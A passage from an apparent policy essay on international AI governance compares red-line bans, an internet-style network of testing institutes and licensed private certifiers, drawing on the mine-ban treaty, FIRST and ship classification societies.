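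Supporters call red lines the "lowest common denominator", meaning that rivals can agree on them even if they agree on little else. Critics can reply that states will ban only what they never wanted to do. The campaign cites a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance that all UNESCO members adopted, but some governments have continued the practice.

Even a modest ban could help officials who wanted their own government to comply, and members could add stricter bans later. Countries could also agree on red lines without the largest powers. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines has never included the United States, China or Russia, but most countries joined and the legal trade in mines nearly disappeared. The treaty has weakened since 2025, when five of Russia's neighbours decided to leave because they feared an attack. A ban on AI would face similar pressure if members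 thought a rival outside it was gaining an advantage.

### A network without a centre

Norway and Finland's Call for Control suggested a new international institution. The internet policy writer Konstantinos Komaitis objects to this idea in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026), though he supports the appeal's requests for testing and independent evaluation. He would build up skilled institutions in many countries and connect them rather than put one organisation in charge.

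The internet works somewhat like this, with no single body running all of it. The Internet Engineering Task Force develops technical standards, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names, and regional registries distribute the numbers that identify computers.

In 1988 a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet, and the response was poorly coordinated. Separate emergency teams soon formed for different networks and countries. In 1990 they created the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to exchange information, while each team remained responsible for its own network.

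An AI institute in Nairobi could likewise discover that a model misinterprets symptoms described in Swahili. A British institute could repeat the test, and the network could warn hospitals in other countries. In the earlier hypothetical case of the stolen model weights, the network could also have warned the South Korean bank if the European AI Office had been allowed to pass on the developer's report.

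Members of a global AI policy network would need common testing methods, secure ways to share sensitive information and controlled access to models. They would also need accreditation, so that a developer could trust an institute in Nairobi, for example, with an unreleased model. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists many parts the network could connect, including the national safety institutes, standards organisations and the UN's scientific panel.

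A network takes almost no authority from its members, so they can join it easily but can also ignore it. Internet operators shared information because a weakness in one operator's network threatened the others, but a frontier developer may gain more by keeping a dangerous result secret. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is much more concentrated than the internet, so a few companies can refuse to give the network access to their models.

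The network could rely on national laws to get information from companies. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, and a new law or agreement could let it share some of what it learns with accredited institutes elsewhere. Without one, the network would depend on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

This design could continue without either producer state, because it partly exists already. If the United States left the current network of institutes, the other members could still test models that companies submitted. They could also test Chinese models whose weights are published, even if China did not participate.

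### Private certifiers

Ball would let competing private organisations do much of the regulating. He proposes this for national law, but governments could also recognise certifiers that other countries have licensed.

A developer would choose whether to take part and which certifier to use. Certifiers could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would examine the whole company, including its research and security practices. Ball prefers examining companies to setting rules for particular models, because developers now change their models almost every week.

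Shipping already uses private inspectors in this way. Many governments let specialist companies, called classification societies, inspect ships on their behalf, and the shipowner usually chooses and pays the society. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke apart off the French coast and spilled thousands of tonnes of oil. An Italian society had certified it as seaworthy, and French courts later held the society partly responsible.

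AI developers could also look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers could lower their standards to win business. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. Competition could also help governments compare which approaches prevented more accidents. But serious AI accidents may be rare, so a careless certifier could look as good as a careful one for years.

If criminals used a certified developer's model to attack a German hospital, the legal protection might also stop the hospital from suing the developer in an American court, even if better safeguards would have prevented the attack. The patient in the Kenyan example might still have a claim, because asking a medical app about a dose is not misuse. A government that recognised foreign certifiers could refuse to recognise the protection from lawsuits for developers they certified, but its citizens would still find it hard to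 collect damages in California.

Britain or the EU could start licensing certifiers without the United States or China. But a Californian developer would gain little from protection against British lawsuits if most of its customers could sue it in America. British hospitals and insurers could make the certificate more valuable by refusing to deal with uncertified developers.
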